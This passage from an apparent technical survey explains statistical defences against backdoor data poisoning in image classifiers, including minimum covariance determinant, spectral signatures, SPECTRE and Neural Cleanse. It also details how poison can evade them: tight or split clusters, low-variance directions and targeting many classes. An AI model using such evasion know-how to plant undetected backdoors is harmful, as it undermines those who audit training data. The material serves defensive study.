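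The tightness that hides a cluster from the Mahalanobis distance also makes a point-like cluster easy to find from the distances between pairs of examples, as Rocke and Woodruff remark. With 64 whitened features, two clean examples are typically about 11 apart, while two examples in a point cluster are 0 apart. Rocke and Woodruff's algorithm therefore starts by deleting exact duplicates. Near-duplicates need a method that looks for unusually dense regions. According to the abstract of *Multivariate Outlier Detection and Cluster Identification*, combining outlier detection with a search for clusters raises the share of outliers that a screen can handle in practice to nearly the theoretical limit.

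### Minimum covariance determinant

Most remedies try to estimate the clean mean and covariance from a subset of the data that contains no poison. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) uses the subset of h examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, where h is at least half of the total, n (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017, *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*). The determinant measures the volume the subset occupies, so examples that stretch the data in some direction tend to be left out. Setting h near n/2 tolerates almost 50% contamination. Some software uses 75% of the data instead, which gives more precise estimates but tolerates only 25% contamination.

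An exact search is infeasible even for small datasets, since 59 examples have about 6 × 10¹⁶ subsets of size 30. The standard approximation, FastMCD, works as follows.

1. Draw p + 1 examples at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance of every example from that mean and keep the h closest.
3. Recompute the mean and covariance from those h, and again keep the h closest. This "concentration step" can never increase the determinant.
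4. Repeat from many random starts with two concentration steps each, take the ten best results, and continue those until they stop changing.
5. Rescale the best covariance, keep every example within the usual 97.5% cutoff, and compute the final mean and covariance from them.

Hubert and colleagues applied the method to 59 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements each. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of them, while the robust distance clearly separated seven.

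The method needs more than twice as many examples as features, and more than five times as many are recommended. At the five-to-one ratio, the 5,500 pictures in the bird class could support 1,100 features, but a class of 500 could support only 100. A regularized version (MRCD) mixes the subset's covariance with a fixed target matrix and works even with more features than examples. It reportedly performed well in simulations with 1,000 dimensions.

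Random starts also limit the method. Each start is free of poison with probability (1 − ε)^(p+1). For the bird class, this is about 1 in 490 with 64 features and practically zero with 512. A later version, DetMCD, replaces the random starts with six fixed ones and is faster.

Tight clusters defeat the method at much lower contamination than its 50% breakdown point suggests. In *Using Angles to Identify Concentrated Multivariate Outliers*, Juan and Prieto (2001) tested FastMCD on clusters whose standard deviation was a tenth of the clean data's, using ten times as many examples as features. The clusters made up 10% of the data, and each was placed at one of two distances, both of which grew with the number of features. At the nearer distance, FastMCD found the whole cluster in 98 of 100 samples with 5 features, in 16 with 10 features, and in none with 20, where the cluster was 11.2 clean standard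 deviations away. Doubling that distance to 22.4 did not help. In one 20-feature sample they examined in detail, FastMCD missed every outlier and would have flagged many clean examples.

A short calculation shows that the criterion itself is partly to blame. Start with a clean subset holding half the data and replace a share s = 2ε of it with a point cluster. By the mixture formula, this multiplies the determinant by

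(1 − s)^p × (1 + sΔ²)

The cluster stretches the subset in one direction but shrinks it in all the others. If the product of these factors is below 1, the subset with the poison has the smaller determinant. With ε = 10%, this holds up to a Δ of about 21 for 20 features, and up to about 1,400 in the bird class with 64 features. Even when the cluster has half the clean variance in each direction, it holds up to a Δ of about 50. These figures are rough and slightly understate the problem, because a subset that includes the poison needs fewer clean examples, so these can be the most central ones.

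None of this contradicts the 50% breakdown point, which rules out only arbitrarily large errors.

Clusters as spread out as the clean data are easier to find, but the search still fails when there are too many outliers. Filzmoser reports that with 1,000 examples and 30 features, FastMCD gave the correct solution for at most 24% outliers, even when they were very far away. Rocke and Woodruff's hybrid method divides the data into small cells, searches each for its MCD, and refines the results on the full dataset. They judged that it could reliably handle 30–40% contamination in 10 dimensions, 25–35% in 20 and 20–25% in 40. For 800 points in 20 dimensions, with nearly an hour of computing on the machines of the time, the predicted success rate fell from 85% at 30% contamination to 15% at 35%.

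### Forward search

*Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers* (Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli, 2009) describes the forward search as a method that gradually builds up the clean subset and monitors what happens as it grows.

1. Choose a small starting subset, usually little more than p + 1 examples, that doesn't look outlying in two-dimensional views of the data.
2. Compute its mean and covariance and measure every example's Mahalanobis distance from it.
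3. Record the smallest distance among the examples outside the subset.
4. Take the closest m + 1 examples as the next subset, where m is the current size, and repeat until all the data are in.
5. Compare the recorded distances with those from searches on simulated clean data.

When only outliers remain outside the subset, even the nearest is far away, so the recorded distance jumps. If the outliers form a cluster, the jump is temporary, because the first one to enter the subset shifts the mean and covariance slightly, which brings the next one closer. By the end of the search the distances can look normal, so a defender who checks only the final step can miss the cluster.

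Riani and colleagues demonstrate this on 100 forged Swiss banknotes with six measurements each. The distance peaks when the subset has 85 notes. They then compare the first 84, 85, 86 and 87 notes with simulations of the same sizes and find clear evidence of an outlier at the 86th. They conclude that 15 notes are outliers and suggest that these notes, which form a loose cluster, may be the work of a second forger.

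Some jumps happen by chance. If clean data exceeds the simulated limit 1% of the time at each step, a search through 1,000 clean examples will exceed it about ten times. Riani and colleagues therefore use stricter rules for the sequence as a whole.

Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani (2011) state in *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* that the distances are free of masking and swamping as long as the subset contains no outliers. The starting subset must therefore be free of outliers, but a diagonal cluster can get into it. In a plot of any two of the 64 features, the cluster from the beginning of this section is only 1.8 standard deviations from the centre. If the cluster is also tight, its members may enter the subset together early on. The search also takes time, since the bird class needs over 5,000 rounds, each with a new covariance matrix and 5,500 distances.

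### Searching for a revealing direction

Another approach is to look for the direction in which the cluster stands out and then apply the median and MAD to the projected data. The Stahel–Donoho method, from the early 1980s, scores each example by its largest robust z-score in any direction. Checking each feature separately is a poor version of this because it covers only 64 directions. A search through every direction would include the diagonal and find the cluster there.

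Nobody can try every direction, so the method samples them. Peña and Prieto (2007) describe the usual scheme in *Combining Random and Specific Directions for Outlier Detection and Robust Estimation*. The program draws p examples at random, fits a flat surface (a hyperplane) through them, projects all the data onto the line perpendicular to it, and computes the robust z-scores. They count a direction as good if the p examples are either all clean or all poisoned. The probability of this is (1 − ε)^p + ε^p. At 30% contamination, it is 2.8% with 10 features and 0.08% with 20. For the bird class, with 64 features, it is about 1 in 450.

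A good direction in this sense is guaranteed to reveal outliers only if they are extremely far away. After whitening, a hyperplane through 64 clean examples has an essentially random orientation, so a cluster at Δ = 10 typically lies only about 1.25 from the centre in the projection, no farther than it would in a single feature. In Juan and Prieto's test with 20 features and 10% contamination, the Stahel–Donoho program found the tight cluster in none of 100 samples at a distance of 11.2 and in all 100 at 22.4. With 20% contamination, it found the cluster in only 24 samples at 22.4.

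Peña and Prieto raise the chance of finding a good direction by drawing the p examples from the same part of the data. Their program picks two examples, projects everything onto the line through them, cuts the line into intervals with equal numbers of examples, and draws p examples from one interval. For 20 features and 30% contamination, they calculate that this raises the chance from 0.08% to 6.4%, or to 79% if the cluster's standard deviation is a tenth of the clean data's. The calculation assumes a very distant cluster and draws from only the two end intervals.

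They also compute some directions directly, using kurtosis. This is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for normal data. A small distant cluster gives the projected data a heavy tail and high kurtosis, while a large one gives them two humps and low kurtosis. For a very distant cluster the value is

1/(ε(1 − ε)) − 3

This gives 9.1 for the bird class and 1.8 at 30% contamination. The procedure has these steps.

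1. Standardize the data with the ordinary mean and covariance.
2. Find the direction with the highest kurtosis, remove it from the data, and repeat in what remains, up to p times.
3. Do the same for the lowest kurtosis.
4. Compute robust z-scores in every direction found and set aside the examples that exceed a cutoff.
5. Estimate the mean and covariance from the rest, and put back any example that is close enough by Mahalanobis distance. Repeat until none returns.

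The method tends to miss clusters when the kurtosis of the contaminated data is close to 3. Peña and Prieto place the switch from high to low kurtosis at 28.9% contamination, but the formula equals 3 at 21.1%, and 28.9% is what remains when 21.1% is subtracted from 50%. Their simulations fit the lower value. With 20 features and a distant cluster as spread out as the clean data, kurtosis alone succeeded in none of 100 samples at 20% contamination, in one at 30% and in 60 at 40%.

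Adding random directions fills part of this gap. The combined program, which uses one direction of highest kurtosis, one of lowest and 10p random ones, succeeded in 99, 49 and 45 of the same samples. Across all the simulations, it found every outlier 97.5% of the time, compared with 90.1% for Stahel–Donoho and 74.9% for FastMCD. It was also much faster, taking 17 seconds to process 100 datasets of 300 examples and 20 features each, compared with 452 seconds for Stahel–Donoho and 731 for FastMCD. None of the simulations used more than 20 features, so they are weak evidence about representations with several hundred.

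In very high dimensions, even the ordinary covariance matrix cannot be estimated well. Navarro-Esteban and Cuesta-Albertos (2020), in *High-dimensional outlier detection using random projections*, avoid estimating it by projecting normal data onto several random lines and applying a one-dimensional outlier rule to each, with a threshold adjusted for the number of features and examples. Projecting the data only onto the directions in which they vary most takes less computation, and is the subject of the next section.

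### When the distances are right but the scale is wrong

A defender may recover only the shape of the clean covariance, not its scale, because the compact subset used to estimate it understates the spread of the clean data. The usual correction multiplies all distances by a constant so that their median matches the median expected for normally distributed clean data. Rocke and Woodruff show how a large cluster distorts this correction.

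They take 600 clean and 400 outlying points in 20 dimensions and assume that the method has found the right shape. The expected median distance for clean data is 4.397, so the correction scales all the distances to make the 500th smallest equal 4.397. But if the outliers are all farther out than those 500 points, the 500th point is five-sixths of the way through the clean points, where the distance should be 5.096. Every distance therefore comes out at 0.86 times its correct value.

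A cutoff of 6.732 would normally flag one clean point in a thousand. On the shrunken distances it flags about five in a million, and the correct cutoff would have been 5.81. Outliers that score between 5.81 and 6.732 go unflagged, even though only the scale of their distances is wrong. This is another case of the median drifting under contamination.

Rocke and Woodruff correct the scale with a second pass. They recompute the mean and covariance from the points the first pass did not flag, enlarge the covariance by a known factor to allow for the missing tail, and test every point again.

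The opposite error, flagging clean examples, is common when few or no outliers are present. Riani and colleagues found that tests based on robust distances often flag at least one point in far more clean datasets than intended, in one case 88.6% of them instead of 1%. The chi-squared cutoffs are exact only when the defender knows the true mean and covariance. When the defender estimates these from a subset of the data, the largest distances among clean points are larger than the cutoffs allow for.

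## Filtering by the direction of greatest variance

In the earlier example with 64 whitened features, 500 near-identical planes at Δ = 10 had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9, while the average clean bird had 69. The planes stretch the class along the line between the two centres, where the variance is 9.2, compared with 0.9 in every other direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared distance along this line by 9.2, which makes the planes look close.

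A spectral filter uses the same mean and covariance but scores examples only along the direction in which the data vary most, and it doesn't divide by the variance. In this direction, the planes' squared distance from the mean is about 83, while the birds' averages 1.8. The high variance hides the cluster when a score divides by it, but it also makes the spectral filter choose this direction, where the cluster is easy to detect.

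The planes still distort the mean and the standard deviation. Their z-score in this direction is only 3.0, so a cutoff of 3.5 would miss all of them. But a defender who removes a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples only needs the planes to rank above the clean examples. They do, because the centre of a minority cluster lies (1 − ε)Δ from the overall mean, while the clean centre lies only εΔ from it. A mean-based filter can therefore do as well as a median-based one, but it fails when the direction of greatest variance does not separate the planes from the clean examples.

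### Spectral signatures step by step

The best-known filter of this kind is the spectral signatures method of Tran and colleagues. It works as follows.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset and compute a representation R(x) for every example.
2. Within each class, compute the mean representation R̄ and subtract it from each example's representation.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector, v. This is the unit vector along which the class varies most.
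4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)². Squaring matters because v could equally well point the opposite way.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from every class (one and a half times the assumed number of poisoned ones) and retrain from a random start.

Simpler scores did not work as well. When Tran and colleagues plotted the lengths of the representations for 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned pictures, the two groups overlapped heavily. Projecting the representations onto a random direction did not separate the two groups either.

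### Raw pixels or learned features

This calculation fails on raw pixels. It failed even when Tran and colleagues turned off the random flips and shifts that move the trigger around during training. A rough estimate shows why. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel moves a picture by at most √3, or about 1.7, so in the bird class the mark adds at most 0.25 to the variance in any direction. If the average brightness of the pictures has a standard deviation of 0.1, brightness alone produces a variance of about 31. The direction of greatest variance will therefore reflect something like brightness, and the filter would remove unusually light and dark pictures.

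During training, the network learns to respond strongly to the trigger and to ignore much of the variation in brightness. The defender should therefore use learned features when the trigger is small.

Using learned features means choosing a layer. Tran and colleagues found that many of the later layers worked, and they reported results for the second-to-last residual unit (a block of layers near the end of the network) because it removed the most poisoned images on average. A real defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, so they can't choose a layer this way. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, Zhao (2026) notes that the filter is only as good as the representation, and that an adaptive attacker can try to hide the cluster in it.

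### How far away the cluster must be

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the filter works. Suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned examples have a variance above σ² in any direction. The filter can then separate the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least

6σ²/ε

"Separate" here means that some threshold along v has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it.

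The proof uses the mixture formula from the previous section. The cluster adds ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between the means to the variance along the line that joins them. When the condition holds, this is much more than σ², so the direction of greatest variance, v, must point largely along that line. Projecting the data onto v preserves at least 82% of the distance between the means, so the projected means are at least 2σ/√ε apart. A threshold halfway between them is therefore at least σ/√ε from each. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share 1/k² of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations from its mean. Setting k = 1/√ε shows that at most a share ε of either group falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

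The table gives the distance this requires, in units of σ. The last column uses a finite-sample version of the theorem, which replaces the 6 with 10 and needs a number of examples that grows with the number of features divided by ε.

| Poisoned share ε | Required Δ | Required Δ, finite-sample version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 10 |
| 9.1% (bird class) | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| 1% | 24.5 | 31.6 |
| 0.01% | 245 | 316 |

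Each time the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the required distance grows tenfold. At 0.01%, or 100 examples in a million, that distance is too large for most representations. This is another reason to screen by class or by source.

The constants are not exact limits, and Tran and colleagues say they made no effort to optimize them. Their measurements show that the filter can work at shorter distances. Adding 500 marked planes moved the mean of the bird representations by 6.19. The planes made up one-eleventh of the class, so their mean was 11 times as far from the clean mean, or 68 away. The largest singular value of the clean birds was 1,194, and dividing it by the square root of 5,000 gives a standard deviation of 16.9 in the direction where they vary most. The planes were therefore about 4.0 standard deviations away, half of the 8.1 that the theorem requires. The same calculation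 gives 5.6 for marked cars in the cat class.

The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than Tran and colleagues' claim that removing the top ε share essentially guarantees the removal of all the poison. The theorem allows almost as many clean examples as poisoned ones above the threshold, because a share ε of a large clean group can be as numerous as the whole poisoned cluster. In practice, clean scores usually have lighter tails than Chebyshev's inequality allows for, so the filter does better.

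### When clean variation hides the cluster

The theorem measures distance in units of σ, the largest standard deviation in any direction, while the Mahalanobis distance uses the spread of the clean data in the cluster's direction. These units can differ greatly, so a cluster can lie far outside the clean data along a direction in which clean examples hardly vary, yet add little variance compared with the variance in some other direction.

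Suppose the birds have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, which might correspond to the background of the picture, and 1 in every other. Suppose also that the planes vary as much as the birds, but their mean is 10 away from the birds' mean along one of the narrow directions. This difference adds ε(1 − ε)Δ², or 8.3, to the variance in that direction and brings it to 9.3. The variance in the background direction is 100, so the filter picks the background direction. The planes and birds have the same mean in that direction, so the filter removes pictures with unusual backgrounds, whether they show birds or planes. The two means would have to be about 35 apart before the direction that separates them had the greatest variance.

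Replacing the mean with the median does little to fix this. Even if the defender centred the data on the exact clean mean, the planes' contribution would rise only from ε(1 − ε)Δ² to εΔ², or from 8.3 to 9.1, still far below 100. The median and MAD would help if the filter had chosen the right direction to project onto, but here it has not.

Based on the figures above, the planes in the real bird class added about 384 to the variance along the line between the two means, which exceeded the largest clean variance of 285. For the cars among the cats, the added variance was 539 and the largest clean variance was 207.

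Tran and colleagues also tested the filter on more varied clean data. They merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added marked pictures of cars labelled as pets. The filter removed every poisoned picture in all eight runs. However, this was a mild test because cats and dogs are similar, and later experiments found many attacks whose signal lay in directions of low variance.

### Why coordinate-wise medians get worse with dimension

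Statisticians and computer scientists have studied the closely related problem of estimating the clean mean when an adversary controls a share ε of the data. An obvious method is to take the median of each feature separately. In one dimension, this limits the error to roughly ε standard deviations, however far away the poison is. Diakonikolas and Kane explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) that in d dimensions, the errors in each feature can combine to roughly ε√d.

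We can work this out for the tight cluster of planes at Δ = 10, equally far out in every feature. Each feature's median moves by 0.126, whatever the number of features. With 64 features these shifts combine to 1.0, while the ordinary mean moves by εΔ, or 0.91. With 4,096 features the medians together move by 8.0, most of the way to the planes, and the mean still moves by only 0.91. (If the planes vary as much as the birds, the medians move about as far as the mean with 4,096 features and slightly less with 64.)

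The mean is also vulnerable, because a poisoned cluster shifts it more the farther away the cluster is. Discarding distant points first limits this shift but doesn't eliminate it. A typical clean example is about √d from the centre, so a defender can't discard points at that distance. An attacker who places all the poisoned examples there, in the same direction, moves the mean by ε√d.

The geometric median, which minimizes the total distance to the examples, can also be wrong by about ε√d. The Tukey median is a point that is as central as possible in every projection. Its error doesn't grow with the dimension d, but no one knows an efficient way to compute it in general.

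### Robust mean and covariance filters

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced a filter that solves this problem efficiently. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of examples the filter needs and made it work on ordinary computers.

The filter relies on the inability of a small group of examples to move the mean far without adding a lot of variance. If a share ε of the examples moves the mean by s in some direction, those examples must lie s/ε away on average in that direction, and they add at least about s²/ε to the variance there. With ε = 10%, moving the mean by half a standard deviation takes examples that are 5 standard deviations away on average, and these add 2.5 to a variance that should be 1. So if no direction has too much variance, which the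 defender can check directly, the mean must be close to correct.

For clean data with a known covariance, rescaled so that the variance is 1 in every direction, the loop is as follows.

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining examples.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance. If the variance there is about as large as clean data would produce, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, project the examples onto that direction and look for a distance beyond which there are many more of them than the tails of clean data should contain.
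4. Remove the examples beyond that distance and go back to step 1.

Diakonikolas and Kane show that, for normally distributed clean data, one can set the filter's distance so that at least two-thirds of the examples it removes in each round are outliers. The number of clean examples it removes is therefore less than half the number of outliers it removes. In the bird class, that would be fewer than 250 birds.

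The final error in the mean is of order ε√(log(1/ε)) for data with tails like those of a normal distribution, and of order √ε if the defender knows only that the variance is bounded. Neither error depends on the number of features, d. Achieving the first requires about d/ε² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, and clean data that fit the assumptions.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the mean filter on synthetic data with 10% contamination and 100 to 400 features. The errors of the geometric median and the ordinary mean grew with the number of features, while the filter did almost as well as averaging only the clean examples. Measuring distances from the median in step 3 gave better results than measuring them from the mean. The median is useful there because the filter has already found the direction.

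A similar filter estimates the covariance instead of the mean. It uses squares and products of features in place of the features themselves, and looks for a weighted sum of them that varies more than it would in normal data. The method needs about d²/ε² examples, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For the bird class, that is half a million examples with 64 features and two billion with 4,096. Diakonikolas and colleagues got good results in their experiments with far fewer, using 200 examples per feature.

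In practice, the filters need tuning, because a straightforward implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases. Diakonikolas and colleagues adjusted the tail limit until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed share of outliers, ε, so the user has to guess ε.

The method was also tested on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, whose two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Added noise destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. The filter also removed some of the real data, particularly from people in Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, so they looked like outliers. The filter could likewise remove a small, unusual group of clean training examples.

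These filters estimate the mean, which is easier than finding every poisoned example. Suppose 62 marked pictures in a class of 5,062 lie at Δ = 5. They move the mean by 0.06 and add 0.3 to the variance in one direction. A filter can leave them in place and still return an accurate mean, but the tests below show that a group that small can plant a backdoor. Tran and colleagues tried several training methods built on robust statistics and found that these methods could not reliably detect backdoor examples.

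### How SPECTRE combines the two ideas

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses robust estimates to correct the spectral filter's choice of direction. If the defender knew the clean covariance, whitening with it would give clean data a variance of 1 in every direction. In the varied-backgrounds example, the variance along the background direction would shrink from 100 to 1, while the variance along the planes' direction would stay at 9.3, making it the obvious direction to examine.

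SPECTRE applies this to the representations of the class under suspicion.

1. **Projection.** Centre the representations and keep only the k directions in which they vary most.
2. **Robust estimation.** Estimate the clean mean and covariance in those k directions with the filters of Diakonikolas and colleagues.
3. **Whitening.** Rescale all the examples, clean and poisoned, with these estimates.
4. **Scoring.** Give each example a quantum entropy score, explained below, and remove the highest-scoring ones.

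The projection is necessary because the CIFAR-10 representations have 4,096 features and each class has only about 5,000 examples. If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. If k is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean data have heavy tails, which distort the covariance estimate.

No single k worked for every attack. With k = 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case, and with k = 100 it removed 86.8% on average and 4% in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues therefore run the method for many values of k. Each time, they whiten the data with the covariance of the examples that remain. They keep the k that gives the highest average score, since successfully removed poison should stand out strongly from the remaining examples. Choosing k this way raised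 the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%, close to the results they got when they used knowledge of the poison to pick the best k.

The covariance filter assumes that the data have mean zero, so step 2 begins by splitting the examples into two halves and subtracting each example in one half from its partner in the other. The differences have mean zero if both partners are clean, but one poisoned partner contaminates the pair, so 9.1% contamination among examples becomes about 17% among pairs.

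### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, the defender could score each example by its squared distance from the centre in all k directions, which is a robust version of the Mahalanobis distance. Another option is to use only the direction of greatest variance, as the plain spectral filter does. The quantum entropy score is a compromise between them. It is

τ(h) = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1))

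Here h is a whitened example, S is the covariance of all the whitened examples, I is the identity matrix, ‖S‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the weights. A principal direction with variance λ gets the weight exp(α(λ − 1)/(‖S‖ − 1)).

With α = 0, all directions count equally. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction a weight of e⁴, or about 55, compared with a weight of 1 for a direction with the expected variance of 1. If 64 directions remain and the poison has inflated the variance of only one, that direction receives 46% of the total weight.

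Hayase and colleagues compared the scores on three attacks with one, two or three clusters. To create several clusters, the attacker divides the poisoned pictures into groups and changes a different pixel in each group. The table shows how many poisoned pictures each score missed after robust whitening.

| Attack | All directions equal (α = 0) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
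| One cluster, 500 poisoned | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two clusters, 250 poisoned | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three clusters, 62 poisoned | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Using only the top direction did badly on the largest attack, where the poisoned pictures varied widely in several directions and the top direction was 36 degrees from the line between the clean and poisoned means. Using all directions equally did badly on the smallest attack, where the poison stood out in one direction and the others added mostly noise. Setting α = 4 was best or tied for best each time. The attacks differ in both the number of clusters and the amount of poison, though, so the table can't show which matters more.

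### SPECTRE and the plain filter on CIFAR-10

For their main tests, Hayase and colleagues changed one pixel in pictures of trucks, labelled them "deer" and added them to the 5,000 clean deer pictures. They trained a 32-layer network, applied each filter and retrained. Each filter removed 1.5 times as many pictures as had been poisoned. The table shows the attack success rates before and after filtering. The "plain filter" is Tran and colleagues' method.

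| Poisoned pictures | Success with no filter | Removed by plain filter | Success after plain filter | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0% |

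With 62 and 125 poisoned pictures, the plain filter removed only clean deer, and the backdoor was stronger after retraining. Hayase and colleagues say the plain filter fails with 64 to 256 poisoned pictures, but with 250 the backdoor's success rate stayed about the same.

It isn't clear that removing clean deer caused the increase. With 125 poisoned pictures, the filter discarded about 187 clean ones, which raised the poisoned share only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and runs can differ widely. In a three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned pictures, the plain filter again removed none of them, yet the success rate fell from 61.6% to 34.8%. It is clearer that the filter missed every poisoned picture at these counts.

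Splitting the poison among several triggers weakens the plain filter further, because each smaller cluster adds less variance in its own direction. With 500 poisoned pictures split between two trigger pixels, the plain filter removed 172 of them, and the attack still succeeded 91.4% of the time when test pictures carried both pixels. SPECTRE removed 495 and reduced the success rate to zero.

The plain filter also did badly when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. It removed 19 of 500 poisoned pictures, while SPECTRE removed 493. In clean-label attacks, where the attacker altered pictures that really showed deer, SPECTRE removed every poisoned picture whenever the attack had succeeded more than 10% of the time.

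Hayase and colleagues also removed parts of SPECTRE to see which ones mattered. On the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned pictures, the method caught none without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it used the robust one. Whitening with the ordinary covariance gives every direction of the combined data the same variance, including the one the poison had stretched. The score then weights all directions equally and becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which has the masking problem described in the previous section.

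The results depend on which classes the attacker chooses. Hayase and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other pairs of source and target classes. For the one-pixel attack with 500 pictures, the plain filter removed between 195 and 491 of them, and in six of the nine pairs the attack still succeeded more than 35% of the time. SPECTRE removed at least 493 in every pair. (Tests from 2026 come up in the next section.)

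SPECTRE had trouble when the attacker spread 125 poisoned pictures over three pixels. It removed fewer than half of them in five of the nine pairs. When the attacker used marked dogs labelled as cats, SPECTRE removed only one, and the attack's success rate rose from 53.3% to 66.8% after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. If so, the defender would have to look at an earlier layer, because even a perfect estimate of the clean covariance can't separate merged groups.

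## Finding the suspicious class and the cluster inside it

The plain spectral filter cannot identify which class the attacker chose, so a defender who assumes 500 poisoned pictures removes 750 from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 7,500 in all. A defender who knew the poisoned class could keep the 6,750 pictures removed from the other nine.

Many methods therefore work in two stages. They first compute one number for each class and use the median and the MAD to find a class whose number is an outlier. Then they look for the poisoned examples inside that class.

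### One number per class

The best-known comparison of this kind is Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019), which inspects a trained model and needs only a few clean pictures. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures from other classes to that class. Making the model label a ship "cat" normally requires changing many pixels, but if "cat" is the backdoor's target class, a patch about as small as the trigger is enough. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) explain in *UMD* that the method assumes the patch for the attacker's target class will be much smaller than the patches for all the others.

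Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 12, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 88, 93 and 101 pixels, and the 12-pixel patch belongs to the bird class. The median is 79 and the scaled MAD is 13.3. The bird patch is 67 pixels smaller than the median, so its robust z-score is 5.0, ignoring the sign. Neural Cleanse calls this score the anomaly index and flags a class with an unusually small patch if the index is above 2. No other class scores more than 1.7.

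The ordinary z-score of the birds' patch is only 2.5, and the ceiling for one outlier among ten values is 2.85.

The cutoff of 2 is loose. If patch sizes are normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes fall far enough below the median to be flagged. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 21% with ten clean classes and 90% with 100. When Xiang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged four of ten clean CIFAR-10 models. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, write that a value with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier, but 95% is roughly the share of clean values with an index below 2, which doesn't give the probability that a value above 2 is an outlier.

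### Few classes, uneven classes and many attacked classes

The index cannot single out a class when there are only two. The median lies halfway between the two values, so both are the same distance from it. That distance is also the unscaled MAD, so both classes always score 0.67.

In computer security, the labels are often just "malicious" and "benign". Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, note that Neural Cleanse needs finer labels than these. They can skip the search for the suspicious class because they know the attacker wants malware to pass as harmless. An attacker who cannot change the labels has to do this by putting the poison among the benign examples.

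Three classes are little better. The MAD is then the smaller of the two gaps around the middle value, so patches of 79, 80 and 84 pixels give the last class an index of 2.7, although nothing about it is odd. (It would escape here only because its patch is large, not small.)

Uneven class sizes cause a different problem, since the index treats every class as equally noisy. Suppose each class's number is an average of scores with a standard deviation of 1, and one class has 5,000 examples while nine have 50 each. The averages of the small classes vary by about 0.14 by chance, and the average of the large class by only 0.014. If poison shifts the large class by 0.2, the shift is 14 times that class's random error, but its index is only about 1.4. If instead nine classes are large and one is small, the small class will exceed an index of 2 in one direction or the other about 84% of the time without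 any poison. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies poisoning in datasets with uneven classes and gives this kind of noise as one reason many defences weaken there.

The index also fails when the attacker targets half of the classes. Suppose four more classes in the ten-patch example have backdoors, and the patch sizes are now 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 80, 84, 88, 93 and 101. The median is then 47.5, which is far from every patch size, and the scaled MAD is 53.4. The birds' index falls from 5.0 to 0.7, and no class scores much above 1.

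Xiang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 against attacks with different numbers of source and target classes. It detected 55% of the attacks that sent every class to one target, but only 20% of those that linked five source classes to five targets, and 20% of those that linked two sources to two targets. The number of targets is unlikely to explain both low rates, because the MAD can cope with two unusual classes in ten. A more likely reason is that each backdoor in these attacks worked on only one source class. Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that turns pictures from *every* other class into the target, and a backdoor that works on one class makes such a patch only slightly easier to find.

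### UMD and the MAD without the suspects

Xiang and colleagues' method, UMD, looks for a patch or faint pattern for each ordered pair of source and target classes. Ten classes give 90 pairs, so five attacked pairs make up 5.6% of the values, instead of the half that five attacked classes would make up with one value per class.

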